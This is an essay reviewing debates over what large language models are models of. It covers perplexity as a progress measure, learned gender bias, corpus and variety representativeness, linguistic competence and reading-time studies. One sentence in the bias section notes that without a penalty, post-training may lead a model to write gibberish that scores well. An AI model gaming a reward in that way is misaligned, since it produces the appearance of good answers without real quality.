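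The true distribution also has to cover sentences that nobody has written. Their frequency in any finite collection is zero, but some are clearly more likely than others. So the distribution can't just be a record of frequencies, and must describe some process that could have produced different texts. Jelinek's group at IBM had a good interpretation of a sentence's probability, as the chance that the user of a dictation machine would say those words next. Noam Chomsky's 1969 claim that the notion was useless under any known interpretation therefore seems too strong. But the IBM interpretation was good because it concerned particular people doing a particular job, and "English" doesn't specify the people or the job.

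It seems best to say that there are many true distributions, one for each well-specified population of texts and way of sampling from it, and that "the true distribution of English" does not identify any of them. For a model trained on the web, the distribution that comes closest to satisfying Resnik's assumption about sampling is the one its developers defined by choosing the sources and weights, because the training text does come from it. Treating a low loss as evidence about English requires a further argument about how English is related to the training distribution.

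### What a loss figure measures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, of a very large body of data. He proposes using perplexity as a common measure to compare developers' models and set shared safety standards. Companies would adopt limits based partly on loss and commit not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. To start, Pachocki published OpenAI's own record.

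The chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed its figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they found that log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, some seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the chart uses natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2, so perplexity itself was falling by about 2% a year, and then by about 14%.

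OpenAI tested all the models on the same held-out text, which came from its own codebase, so the results show only that newer models are better at predicting OpenAI's code. They are probably better at predicting other kinds of text too, but they might have improved on code because OpenAI trained them on more of it. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern soon after the figures came out.

The two-source example shows how this could happen. On text from the 60% source, the model that gives the word a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.52 bits, and the model that gives it 50% has a loss of 1 bit. A developer could lower the loss from 1.52 bits to 1 bit just by changing the weights from 20/80 to 80/20. The same change would raise the loss on text from the 10% source from 0.52 bits to 1 bit, but a developer who tested only on the 60% source wouldn't notice.

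Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, offers some evidence against the worry. He measured 19 publicly downloadable models on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all newer than the models' training data. Perplexities on the three collections correlated strongly, though those on single datasets correlated less reliably, and he concludes that the choice of code doesn't matter much. This is reassuring about the ranking of models, but the models ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, and the largest will usually beat the smallest on any kind of text, which by itself would produce a strong correlation. The result also doesn't show how much of OpenAI's 14% came from a change in its training mixture.

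Losses are also hard to compare because they are usually averaged per token, and models can divide the same text into different tokens. If a passage costs 200 bits, a model that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 2 bits per token, and one that splits it into 80 has a loss of 2.5, though both predict the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Ord suspects that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's corresponding curve that December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It also falls over time, but the heights of the two companies' curves can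 be compared only if both measured the same text in the same units.

Models with similar loss can also differ in usefulness. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's chart, although they are almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. Ivanov estimates that, at a fixed perplexity, models' scores on a general index of capabilities still rise over time, about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models. He also gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to text that does occur, but it could be as capable as you like.

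### Nurses, definitions and prejudice

Suppose, despite these doubts, that there is a distribution of human text to approximate. Resnik argues that a model that approximates it well will inevitably pick up the prejudices of the people who wrote the text. He considers three statements that he takes to be true in America today: nurses are healthcare workers, a nurse on duty will probably be dressed in blue, and a nurse at a formal event will probably be wearing a dress.

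Being a healthcare worker is part of what "nurse" means, but facts about what nurses wear could change tomorrow without changing the word's meaning. Inferences from those facts also differ morally. Resnik sees nothing wrong with guessing from the colour of someone's work clothes that they are a nurse. But at a party it would be wrong to assume that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit, even if the statistics supported the guess.

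In text, all of these facts show up as patterns in which words occur together. "Nurse" occurs more often near "hospital" than near "theater" because of its meaning, and more often near "she" than near "he" because of how society assigns jobs. Training rewards a network for predicting either pattern, and the loss does not distinguish the one that reflects a definition from the one people shouldn't act on. Removing the bad patterns from the text one by one would not be enough, because networks also learn indirect connections. For example, *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae rarely come up together, but a network can connect them because "outnumbered" often occurs with each.

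The arithmetic of divergence supports part of this. Suppose that in some context where nothing indicates the nurse's sex, "she" comes next 90% of the time and "he" 10%. A model that gave each a 50% probability would have an average loss 0.53 bits higher than one that matched those frequencies. Pretraining therefore pushes a base model away from even-handed pronouns, because they would make it worse at predicting that text.

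Resnik also offers a formula for harmful bias. It takes the inverse of the divergence between a system's output and the output it would give without information it ought not to use, such as a person's sex. As printed, the formula seems backwards, because a system that ignored the forbidden information would have zero divergence and therefore infinite bias. The divergence itself would work as the measure, and his argument doesn't depend on the formula.

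He goes too far, though, in claiming that language models have "no basis" for telling the three statements apart. People often write "male nurse" and hardly ever "healthcare nurse". When a nurse has never had anything to do with healthcare, they are puzzled or suspect fraud. They also write complaints about people who mistake women doctors for nurses. A network that captures these patterns will predict text better, so training favors encoding the differences, including the moral one.

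Resnik admits that he can't prove networks fail to make the distinctions, but thinks the burden of proof lies with those who believe they do. He also refuses to accept a model's answers as evidence, citing a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans as intelligent and ambitious but showed prejudice based on dialect. The study is good evidence that a model can say the right things about a group and still treat its members unfairly. It doesn't show that the network lacks the distinction, since people who know a stereotype is unfair sometimes act on it too.

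A different objection, to Resnik's choice of target, is that bias doesn't follow from being a language model as such. A perfect model of a distribution in which "he" and "she" were equally common after "nurse" would lean neither way. Resnik concedes something like this. He assumes that developers train on a huge, essentially unsystematic sample of human text, and accepts that his conclusions might change if they selected it differently. Developers do select their training text, as the GPT-3 weights show, though not mainly to remove prejudice. Removing it thoroughly would be hard because of the indirect connections. It would also give them a model of text as they think people should write it, whereas Resnik's "true" distribution was meant to be that of the text people actually produce.

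Developers can instead leave the base model unchanged and correct the assistant in post-training. Resnik expects only limited success. The people who rate the answers have biases too, and they are far fewer than the people who wrote the training text. The procedure also penalises the new model for differing too much from the old one, because without that penalty it may learn to write gibberish that scores well. How much prejudice remains must depend on the model and the method, and it cannot be inferred from the definition of a language model.

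Some of Resnik's early readers asked whether biased language models harm anyone. He searched for systematic studies of real-world harm and found hardly any, since almost all the research tests models on hypothetical decisions. He replies that drug companies often delay or abandon a promising drug when laboratory tests suggest it could be harmful. That is a reasonable argument for caution, though how much harm a model does by leaning towards "she" depends on which decisions people let it make.

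## The corpus, a variety of language or a whole language

"English" can refer to many different distributions of text, so anyone who says what a model represents has to say which texts they mean. The smallest candidate is the training corpus, a larger one is the variety of language that the corpus comes from, and the largest is the whole language. Showing that a model represents a larger candidate takes more evidence, because the model has to be right about more text that its developers never collected.

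### The corpus

Veres (2022), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposes that we call these systems "corpus models". Most of his paper is an argument about grammar. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition describe sentences with rewrite rules, each of which replaces a label with words or further labels. Veres gives a small early example, in which NP is a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase, T an article and N a noun:

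- Sentence → NP + VP
- NP → T + N
- VP → Verb + NP
- T → the
- N → man, ball
- Verb → hit, took

With only these words, the rules generate eight sentences, including "the man hit the ball" and "the ball took the man". Nobody gives a neural network rules like these, and several prominent researchers have taken the success of networks as evidence that language doesn't need such rules. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, called machine translation the final nail in the coffin of symbolic AI, the older approach, which used explicit rules.

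Veres replies with the example of computer code. John Backus of IBM adapted Chomsky's rules to define programming languages, and designers still use such rules to settle which programs are valid. Networks follow these rules well without being told them. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, the best model passed less than 15% of the test cases for introductory programming problems, but GPT-Neo, an open model, made syntax errors in only 3% of its solutions. If success without being given rules showed that English has no grammar, it would also show that Python has none, which is absurd. The success of networks is therefore not evidence for or against a grammar in English. Models have become far better at programming since then, which supports Veres's argument, though it requires only that they produce valid syntax.

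The argument works against Hinton's claim but gives little support to the name "corpus model". A network that is trained on a sample of Python programs, and writes new ones that are nearly always valid, seems to model more than the sample. Veres assumes that it hasn't learnt Python's grammar. Even if he is right, it could still model more than the sample, because a model can leave out its target's mechanism, as Kepler's model of the solar system did.

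Python's rules also allow many programs that people rarely write, such as one in which every variable is named after an unrelated object. Hindle and colleagues, whom Veres cites, found that most of the programs people write are simple and repetitive, partly because programmers write for one another as well as for the machine. A network trained on public code also learns these habits, so it models how programmers use Python at least as much as it models the language its designers defined.

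Veres argues more directly for the name, based on how developers treat their data. GPT-3's developers got better results from a filtered version of Common Crawl than from the raw one, and Veres concludes that such a model captures "the characteristics of the training corpora". Developers also select for quality without defining it. Veres counts 33 uses of "high-quality" in the paper on the Pile, a large public corpus, and finds no definition. Another group scored web pages by how well a model trained on Wikipedia could predict them.

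Veres thinks this is hard to reconcile with the usual defence of statistical models. Peter Norvig, for example, criticises Chomsky for ignoring the noisy and uncertain speech that people must understand every day. But a developer who agrees with Norvig has no obvious reason to throw away badly written pages. Someone who keeps only pages that resemble Wikipedia has, in Veres's words, brought back Chomsky's distinction between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences "by the back door".

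This is a good reason to doubt that the target is everything people write, but it doesn't show that the target is the corpus. The result of an opinion poll depends entirely on who answers the phone, but the poll is still about the voters. Veres also says that the name he proposes makes bias easier to discuss, because we expect a corpus, but not a language, to be biased. But a corpus is biased only compared with something larger. If the corpus were the model's only target, a model that reproduced it perfectly could not be biased.

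Another complaint is that modelling a corpus explains nothing. Ladyman and Nefdt quote the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, who wrote in a 2022 discussion of psychological models that a model of the regularity in a set of data points can be "a convenient summary of data". It doesn't explain why the regularity is there. Van Rooij and Giosuè Baggio had made a broader complaint in *Theory Before the Test* (2021), that psychologists who concentrate on effects may lose sight of the capacities they are supposed to explain. A network may predict, for instance, that people will write "big red bus" and not "red big bus", but the prediction doesn't explain the order.

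Van Rooij is right that a summary is not an explanation. A tide table doesn't explain the tides either, but a good one is more than a summary of past tides, because it gives the right times for next year.

### Text the model has not seen

The Berkeley restaurant guide's corpus had 9,332 sentences. If that corpus were the only target, the best possible model would be a list that assigned each sentence its relative frequency in the corpus and every other sentence a probability of zero. It would fail whenever a user asked for a kind of food in words that no earlier user had chosen.

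Developers try hard to avoid building such a list. Grindrod (2024) points out in *Modelling Language* that a model that perfectly reproduced its training data would be an extreme case of overfitting, fitting the accidents of the data so closely that the model does badly on anything else. To limit overfitting, GPT-3's developers used weight decay, which discourages very large numbers in the network. Grindrod rejects the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of language models to compressed image files because a language model is meant to handle new text, not to reproduce an original as a compressed image does.

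Grindrod also objects that developers train most models further on other material, such as people's ratings of answers, so the models no longer reflect the original corpus alone. Ladyman and Nefdt make the same point and add that some systems search online while they answer. Both points are true of assistants but not of base models. Veres could also reply that the additional training material is data too, and count it as part of the corpus. Models' ability to predict unseen text is a better reason to look for a target larger than the corpus, because base models have this ability as well.

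How much more than its corpus a language model represents depends on what unseen text it can predict. Ladyman and Nefdt treat a corpus as a sample of everything people have actually said or written, and count a language model as a good model of that whole to the extent that it predicts text from outside its corpus. But developers usually take their test text from the same sources as their training text, so a good result may not carry over even to text from a different news agency, as Rosenfeld found.

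A model can leave out or misdescribe much of its target and still be a model of it. Ladyman and Nefdt give the example of Newton's theory of gravity applied to Mercury. The model treats the planet as a point, ignores its magnetic field and gets its orbit slightly wrong. It also places the Sun at rest in space, a feature that physicists need not take to represent anything. They also point out that cosmologists fit statistical models to telescope data and use them to learn about the universe. Similarly, a language model can be a model of both a corpus and whatever the corpus came from.

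On their view, a language model captures some of the "modal structure" of a language, which is roughly what is possible and what is likely in it. They cite several experiments as evidence. In "The letters from my brother are on the table", the verb must agree with "letters", although "brother" is closer. Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether such verbs would be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time with up to four misleading nouns before the verb. But the network was trained for that very task, so the result shows what a network can learn, not what it learns by predicting words. Wilcox and colleagues tested networks that only predicted words. The question "Who did Linda say Vinesh met?" leaves a gap after "met", where the answer would go. When a sentence of this kind wrongly filled the gap, the networks gave the extra word a lower probability.

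Such comparisons are necessary because a low probability doesn't show whether a language forbids a sentence or people just have no use for it. "The bishop alphabetised his otters" is grammatical, but a model should give it a very low probability. "I could of gone" breaks a rule of standard written English, but it is common online. Ladyman and Nefdt accept that grammaticality and probability can differ in this way, and claim only that models give indirect access to rules of grammar. But their phrase "modal structure of language" leaves open whether "could of" is possible in English, which depends on whose English we mean and in what kind of writing.

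### A variety of language

Sociolinguists, who study how language differs between groups and situations, use the term "variety of language". *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2025) defines a variety as a population of texts distinguished by facts outside the texts themselves, mainly the social background of the people who produce them, the situation in which they produce them, and the period. A "text" can be a conversation as well as a book. Twentieth-century novels by Scottish women are a variety, and so are one politician's speeches. The whole of English is also a variety, though linguists mostly use the word for something narrower. Linguists can also call Scots a variety without deciding whether it is a language or a dialect of English.

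Grieve and colleagues claim that every language model is a model of some variety of language, even if nobody knows which. Their reason is that any collection of texts represents "the smallest common variety that encompasses that sample". For example, they say that a few emails and conversation transcripts from Great Britain could be taken to represent British English, though not very well.

But British English is not the smallest variety that contains those texts. British emails and conversations from the same years would be a smaller one, and those of the particular people involved would be smaller still. We could keep specifying who, where and when until the variety contained hardly anything except the corpus. If we take "smallest" literally, Grieve and colleagues' position is close to Veres's.

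In a loose sense, a single corpus represents many varieties at once, some well and some badly, so somebody has to say which of them matters. Grieve and colleagues do this when they blame many of the faults of language models on a mismatch between the variety a model is meant to represent and the variety its corpus actually represents. One of their examples is a corpus meant to represent American English that consists mainly of texts by highly educated, middle-class white people from big coastal cities. They expect a model trained on it to serve speakers of African American English in the South badly. Their explanation makes sense only if the developers' aim determines the target variety. If the corpus determined it, the model's target would be how educated people on the coasts write, and there would be no mismatch.

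We learn very little from the claim that every language model models some variety of a language until someone names the variety. People can then test whether the model represents that variety.

A corpus may also be a mixture that no community produced. Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, imagines a corpus that is 60% Wikipedia, 20% news articles going back to 1987 and 20% social media posts. Each part belongs to a recognisable variety, but no group writes in those proportions. It seems more natural to call a model trained on this corpus a model of several varieties, as Trott allows. The proportions the developers chose then matter mainly when a prompt could come from any of the three varieties.

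### Representative samples

Corpus linguists usually say that a collection of texts has to be representative before we can draw conclusions about a variety of language from it, but they mean different things by "representative". Egbert, Biber and Gray (2022) found ten uses of the word, one of which is little more than praise for the data. In another, a representative sample has the same proportions as the population. In a third, it covers the population's range of variation, whatever the proportions.

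Douglas Biber's 1993 paper on corpus design, which Lancaster University's *Unit 11 Corpus representativeness and balance* reprints in part, belongs with the third. He calls a sample representative to the extent that it includes the full range of variability in a population. Biber says that researchers, who tend to worry most about size, must first define the population by deciding which texts belong to it and what kinds of text it contains. Without that definition, nobody can tell whether a sample is good.

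Biber's examples are the Brown corpus of American English and the Lancaster-Oslo/Bergen corpus of British English. The population for each was all the English texts published in one country in 1961, which the compilers divided into fifteen main categories, such as press reports and mystery fiction. Picking texts at random also requires a list to pick from, called a sampling frame. The British team used a national bibliography for books and a press guide for newspapers and magazines. The Americans used the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island, which Biber considers less representative of what was in print.

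Both teams seem to have used stratified sampling, which means drawing texts from each category separately instead of from the whole list at once. This ensures that rare categories are included. Suppose 1% of a population's texts are mystery novels and we draw 100 texts at random. The chance of getting no mysteries is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If we sample mysteries separately, that chance is zero.

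A few examples of every kind of writing may be enough for a dictionary-maker, but a language model also learns how often words and phrases occur. If its developers want its probabilities to match those of a variety, the corpus must contain these kinds of writing in roughly the right proportions, at least for cases where the context doesn't indicate the kind of text.

Suppose a developer has trained a base model on newspapers and describes it as "a model of English". We could rewrite the claim like this: the model gives accurate probabilities for the words of articles that national daily newspapers in the United Kingdom printed between 2010 and 2019. To check it, we would need to know:

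- which newspapers count, and whether readers' letters, advertisements and reports from news agencies belong to the population;
- where to find a list of all the articles, such as the publishers' archives;
- what kinds of article there are and how common each kind is, counted by articles, by words or by copies sold;
- how the developers chose articles from the list, and what their filters then removed;
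- how often training repeated each kind, and what other text the developers used;
- how well the model predicts a new random sample of the articles, kind by kind, that it did not see in training.

The developers' sampling matters less than the last item. Grieve and colleagues say that a language model's value depends on how accurately its training corpus represents the target variety. But a large model trained on a lopsided crawl of the web might predict British news articles better than a small one trained on a perfect sample of them, because it has seen much more text. If we can test the model on the variety directly, the test articles, rather than the training corpus, have to be representative. Biber's advice then applies to them, so we still have to name the population, find a list of its articles and sample every kind. The corpus still matters because it helps explain the result and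 provides evidence about the kinds of text we can't test.

Nobody has a catalogue of all English texts, so the original claim, that this is a model of English, fails at the start of the list. Biber observes that speech is especially difficult, because no bibliography lists it and people add to it in every conversation. Compilers also face a choice between the language people produce and the language they receive, which Sue Atkins and two colleagues discuss in a 1992 paper, also in the Lancaster unit. Counting what people receive gives enormous weight to a few journalists and broadcasters. A sample of what people produce should include a large share of private conversation and very little long writing, since most people hardly ever write any. Atkins and her colleagues think it is not feasible to collect a representative sample of everything people produce, and recommend that compilers consider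 both production and reception.

### A public language

Grindrod nevertheless thinks that language models can be scientific models of a whole language. He means what Chomsky called an E-language, a language as something external that a community shares, rather than the knowledge in a speaker's head. Many philosophers think of an E-language as a set of conventions, such as the convention that "dog" means dogs or that English adjectives usually come before nouns.

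Grindrod's argument relies on three claims that he thinks all these philosophers accept. Conventions belong to groups, not individuals. A group that has adopted a convention must show it in how its members use language. And the conventions of a language cover all the features that linguists study, from grammar to meaning. He concludes that the best way to find these conventions is to look at a great deal of language from a great many people, which is what developers train language models on. Grindrod admits that the models pick up much besides conventions, including many facts, but thinks it is enough that they pick up the conventions too.

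Chomsky would object that English is not a suitable object for science, because its borders depend as much on politics and culture as on linguistic facts. Some dialects we call German, for example, are very close to ones we call Dutch but unintelligible to speakers of other German dialects. Grindrod answers that an economist who studies wages in the North of England also has to draw a somewhat arbitrary line, and the study is no less scientific for it. He also mentions Ruth Millikan's view that there are only overlapping conventions, which cluster in particular communities. On that view, we can study public language even if "English" does not name a single thing with clear borders.

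These are good answers. The harder problem is to separate the conventions of a language from the other regularities in its texts. Web pages in English very often contain a request to accept cookies, and any decent model of the web will predict it, but the request is not a convention of English. To find out which of a model's regularities are conventions, we need evidence from outside the model, such as whether speakers correct one another for departing from them.

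A scientist can at least say in advance which regularities she cares about. Michael Weisberg calls a modeller's intentions for a model its construal, and Grindrod adopts his account. A construal has four parts. The assignment specifies which parts of the model stand for which parts of the target, and the scope specifies which aspects of the target the model is supposed to capture. Dynamical fidelity criteria set how close the model's output must be to what really happens. Representational fidelity criteria specify whether the model must also produce that output the way the target does.

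A linguist who wanted to use an existing network as a model of English might take the probability of a word to stand for how readily English speakers would use it at that point. The model's scope would be grammar and word choice in adult writing, so what the network has learnt about cookies or planets wouldn't count. She might accept the output as close enough if, in at least 95 of every 100 pairs of sentences that differ only in grammar, the network gives a higher probability to the one that speakers accept. She wouldn't require the network to work as a person does. Another linguist might demand more of the same network and conclude that it is a bad model.

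Grindrod considers the objection that nobody builds language models this way. Developers train a network to predict text and find out afterwards what it has learnt, and the network is too complicated to adjust by hand to fit a construal. He replies that working out the construal can be a project in itself. Researchers can look for the patterns of activity that carry particular grammatical relations, and they can use tests of language ability to decide how to build the next model. For example, the developers of RoBERTa kept the design of BERT, an earlier model that fills in missing words, but dropped one of BERT's training tasks because it made the results worse on a range of tests, including some for grammar and paraphrase.

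He is probably asking for more than he needs. Finding what each part of a network stands for is a huge job, and it matters if we want to learn how a network handles grammar. The imaginary linguist's assignment uses only the output, so she could start testing it right away. She also doesn't need to have built the network, because Weisberg allows different scientists to attach different construals to the same object. The same network can be a model of English for her and a way for a phone company to guess the next word of a text message.

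Her construal doesn't specify which "speakers" it means. "We was" is normal in some dialects of English but a mistake in edited prose. If her test counts it as a mistake, she is testing a model of the standard written variety. To support a claim about the whole language, she would have to run the test separately with speakers of many varieties, or limit her scope to what those varieties have in common. If she widened the scope to include pronunciation, a network trained only on text would have learnt little about it beyond what rhymes and misspellings show.

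### Is a language a complete thing?

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, think that the idea of modelling a language rests on two mistaken assumptions. The first, which they call the assumption of language completeness, is that a language is a complete and stable thing that we can measure and extract from the traces people leave. The second, the assumption of data completeness, is that a data set can contain everything essential about a language.

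Birhane and McGann contrast these with the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that treats language as something people do together rather than a thing they have. They prefer to call it "languaging". It involves bodies, because people use tone, gesture and pauses, and rely on a situation they can both see. People also take part in it jointly, and according to a study Birhane and McGann cite, somebody in an ordinary conversation asks for clarification about every 84 seconds. The participants also have something at stake, such as their standing with each other. A text records little of this, and what it does record stays fixed while people go on changing the language. For example, on social media sites that automatically suppress posts about death or sex, users started to write "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers".

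Birhane and McGann compare language to a river. They write that water taken out of a river is no longer the river, however much you take.

This is a strong case against the view that a corpus contains the whole of English, but it is less clear who holds that view. Birhane and McGann attribute the assumptions to engineers in general, without naming anyone who states them. Resnik's talk of the "true" distribution of a language comes fairly close to the first assumption. But Grindrod accepts Millikan's picture of overlapping conventions, Grieve and colleagues say that varieties have blurred and shifting borders, and Ladyman and Nefdt think a language is probably more like a complex system than a stable object.

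None of them needs a complete language or complete data, because they claim only that a model can represent part of its target. A chemist can use a bucket of water from a river to find out whether the river is polluted. The hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay represented how water moves through the bay but left out its fish.

Birhane and McGann consider a reply of this kind, that science often begins with minimal cases and works up to richer ones. They answer that text without a body is not a minimal case of language. A real one would be something like our exchanges with a baby who can't talk yet, or perhaps with a pet, which are crude but involve bodies, participation and stakes. That is a good answer to someone who says that a chatbot already takes part in language in a small way. But a model of something doesn't have to be a small example of it, just as a climate model can represent rain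 without producing any.

They seem to accept this. Elsewhere they call a language model a map and the words that people produce in text the territory. They say that comparing the two may help engineers judge how well the map fits. They object to people who confuse the map with the territory and conclude that the model is a linguistic agent. So their argument rules out claims that a model is complete and, if their account of language is right, also counts against claims that it is an agent, but it allows for partial models.

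We may still have reason to expect some partial models to be poor. A model can safely leave out whatever has little effect on the part it represents. Mercury's magnetic field hardly affects its orbit, so Newton's model is almost as accurate without it. But a speaker's tone of voice can reverse the meaning of "That's just great", and it affects what the other person says next. A model that has only the transcript will therefore predict the reply less well than one that also has the audio. The missing information matters much less for an encyclopedia article, because its author was writing for strangers and had to put nearly everything they would need on the page.

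## Human linguistic ability as the thing modelled

Many linguists think that the proper subject of their science is a mental ability, the one that lets a person speak and understand sentences they have never met before. Grindrod's public language, by contrast, exists outside any one speaker's head. Someone who calls a language model a model of this mental ability may mean that it accepts and produces the same sentences as people do, that it processes sentences in something like the way people do, or that it learns a language as children do.

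Any of these can be true without the others. A chess program can pick the same move as a grandmaster even though it examines millions of positions she never considers and did not learn the game as she did.

Researchers often sort such claims using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes its three levels. The computational level concerns what a system does and what problem it solves, the algorithmic level concerns how it does this and what representations it uses, and the implementational level concerns its physical machinery. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, mentions two ways of computing the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program starts at the beginning and keeps adding. The other starts from the number to be computed and repeatedly breaks the problem into two smaller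 ones. The programs are identical at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, and either could run on any computer.

The claim about sentences belongs to the computational level and the claim about processing to the algorithmic level. Learning can be studied at all three levels rather than forming one of its own, because one can ask what a learner achieves, by what steps, and with what changes in the brain.

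Much of the recent argument took place in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints a long article together with other researchers' comments on it. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) argues that language models can "serve as model systems" for studying language but don't replace linguistic theory. The journal published 25 commentaries, many of them hostile, and Futrell and Mahowald replied in April 2026.

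### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky distinguishes linguistic competence, a speaker's internal knowledge of a language, from performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. If a tired speaker says "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" and immediately corrects herself, she has made an error of performance that doesn't reflect a gap in her competence. Her memory, her attention and what she wants to talk about also affect what she says, so a corpus is a product of many causes besides competence.

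Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, conclude that language models are useless for linguistics. They regard language as a computational system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, some of which never become speech. In their view, people produce text by flattening these structures into strings, and a language model analyses the probabilities of strings, much as Markov analysed sequences of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's verse.

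The philosopher Gabe Dupre made a narrower objection in 2021. Developers train networks to predict performance, so a network that succeeds may have fitted the combined effects of competence and everything else that affects performance, rather than isolating competence. This is a serious problem because training rewards a network for predicting people's slips as well as their grammar.

Linguists cannot observe competence directly in people either. Futrell and Mahowald point out that even a speaker's judgement that a sentence sounds wrong depends partly on the sentence's length and plausibility and on the speaker's memory. Linguists deal with this by comparing sentences that differ in only one respect, and networks need to be tested the same way. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" 64 times the probability of "The ancient crustaceans expired", whose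 words are rarer. But in a test that compared "are" with "is" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", GPT-2 gave the correct verb the higher probability after every plural subject and after 79% of singular subjects. People got 85% right on the same task.

A network could score well by using a shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues, whose work Futrell and Mahowald describe, therefore trained networks on English-like text in which the subject always stood right next to its verb. The text fitted the rule that a verb agrees with its subject and the rule that it agrees with the nearest noun equally well. In test sentences where the rules required different verb forms, the networks, like people, preferred agreement with the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets is on the table".

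Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that Bolhuis and colleagues infer from a network's training on strings that it can represent only strings. Children learn from streams of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. This comparison refutes the argument that a statistical model is the wrong kind of thing to have grammatical structure. But Dupre's question remains open, because a network may represent subjects and verbs and still mix information about grammar with information about people's habits.

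One could also deny that there is any competence to model. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, follows the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak, who defined language as the totality of what people say and write. On this view, rules of grammar are only frequent patterns and exceptions are rare ones, so language models model all there is to language. But speakers recognise "The ancient crustaceans expired" as English even if they have never come across it. Mańczak could say that the pattern of article, adjective, noun and verb is very frequent, but then speakers must know such patterns and apply them to new words, which is at least a modest version of competence.

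### Aliens, sharks and dolphins

Futrell and Mahowald use a principle from the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins to explain why a network that matches people's sentences should also work as people do. An easy problem, such as sorting a list of numbers, has scores of solutions, but a hard problem with many competing constraints has few, so two systems that solve it have probably ended up with similar solutions. Vision is the best example. When engineers trained networks to recognise objects, the early layers came to detect edges, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the later layers resembled later stages of visual processing in primates.

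Resnik doubts that this carries over to language, which he thinks consists of several very different problems. Evolution also solves the same problem in different ways. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins by listening for echoes. He imagines two aliens who arrive on Earth, read nearly everything ever written within a year, become superb conversationalists and let scientists probe their brains freely. Resnik sees no reason to expect those brains to work like ours, and he calls the inference that they do the "argument from amazingness".

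Futrell and Mahowald reply that people seem to process sounds, grammar and meaning together, which would make language one hard problem after all. They also say that dolphin scientists would learn a lot from a shark whose brain they could probe.

Researchers studying a shark would surely learn what catching prey requires, and which parts of the dolphin's method another animal can do without. But this doesn't make the shark a model of the dolphin. Resnik draws a comparison with medicine, where researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferrets' lungs are like ours in the relevant ways, and study tumours in mice because mice share the relevant genes.

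For language, the corresponding evidence is weak. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) reviews a 2021 study in which Schrimpf and colleagues used the internal activity of language models to predict recordings of people's brain activity. The predictions were quite good, but some untrained networks also had some predictive success. Feghhi and colleagues later reanalysed the same brain scans and argued that simple features such as sentence length and word position explained much of the success.

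### Reading times

Experiments on reading test the claim about processing more directly. Psycholinguists call the negative log probability of a word, measured in bits, its surprisal. Developers average the same quantity to get the loss. According to surprisal theory, the time a reader spends on a word rises in proportion to its surprisal. If a word's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the reader should slow down by the same amount as when it falls from 0.002 to 0.001, because each change adds one bit. If reading time depended linearly on the probability itself, the first change would slow the reader 400 times as much as the second.

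People read more slowly at words to which a language model assigns low probability, though studies disagree about the exact relationship between probability and reading time. Smith and Levy found a logarithmic relationship in 2013, Brothers and Kuperberg found a linear one in 2021, and Shain and colleagues, with much more data, found a logarithmic one again in 2024. Wilcox and colleagues tested surprisal theory, which predicts this slowdown, in 11 languages.

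In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler compared 13 language models from two families, GPT-Neo and OPT, on two sets of reading data. Within each family, the larger models were better at predicting text but worse at predicting how long people spent on each word. In particular, they underestimated the time people spent on names. Oh and Schuler suspect that memorisation is the cause. A large model is trained on so much text that it gives "Ouagadougou" a high probability after "the capital of Burkina Faso", but many English readers would slow down at the name.

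Learning the capital of Burkina Faso makes a model better if its target is text, but can make it worse if its target is an ordinary reader, who may not know the capital.

Language models also predict reading times poorly for sentences whose grammar misleads people. Most people stumble at the last word of "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they have taken "raced" as the main verb and have to start again. Huang and colleagues (2024) collected reading times from 2,000 people for several kinds of misleading sentence. They used ordinary sentences to estimate how much each bit of the models' surprisal slows reading, then predicted the delays at the difficult words. The actual delays were far longer, and the models didn't correctly predict which kinds of sentence were hardest. The models assign "fell" a low probability, but that probability doesn't capture the work of repairing the sentence.

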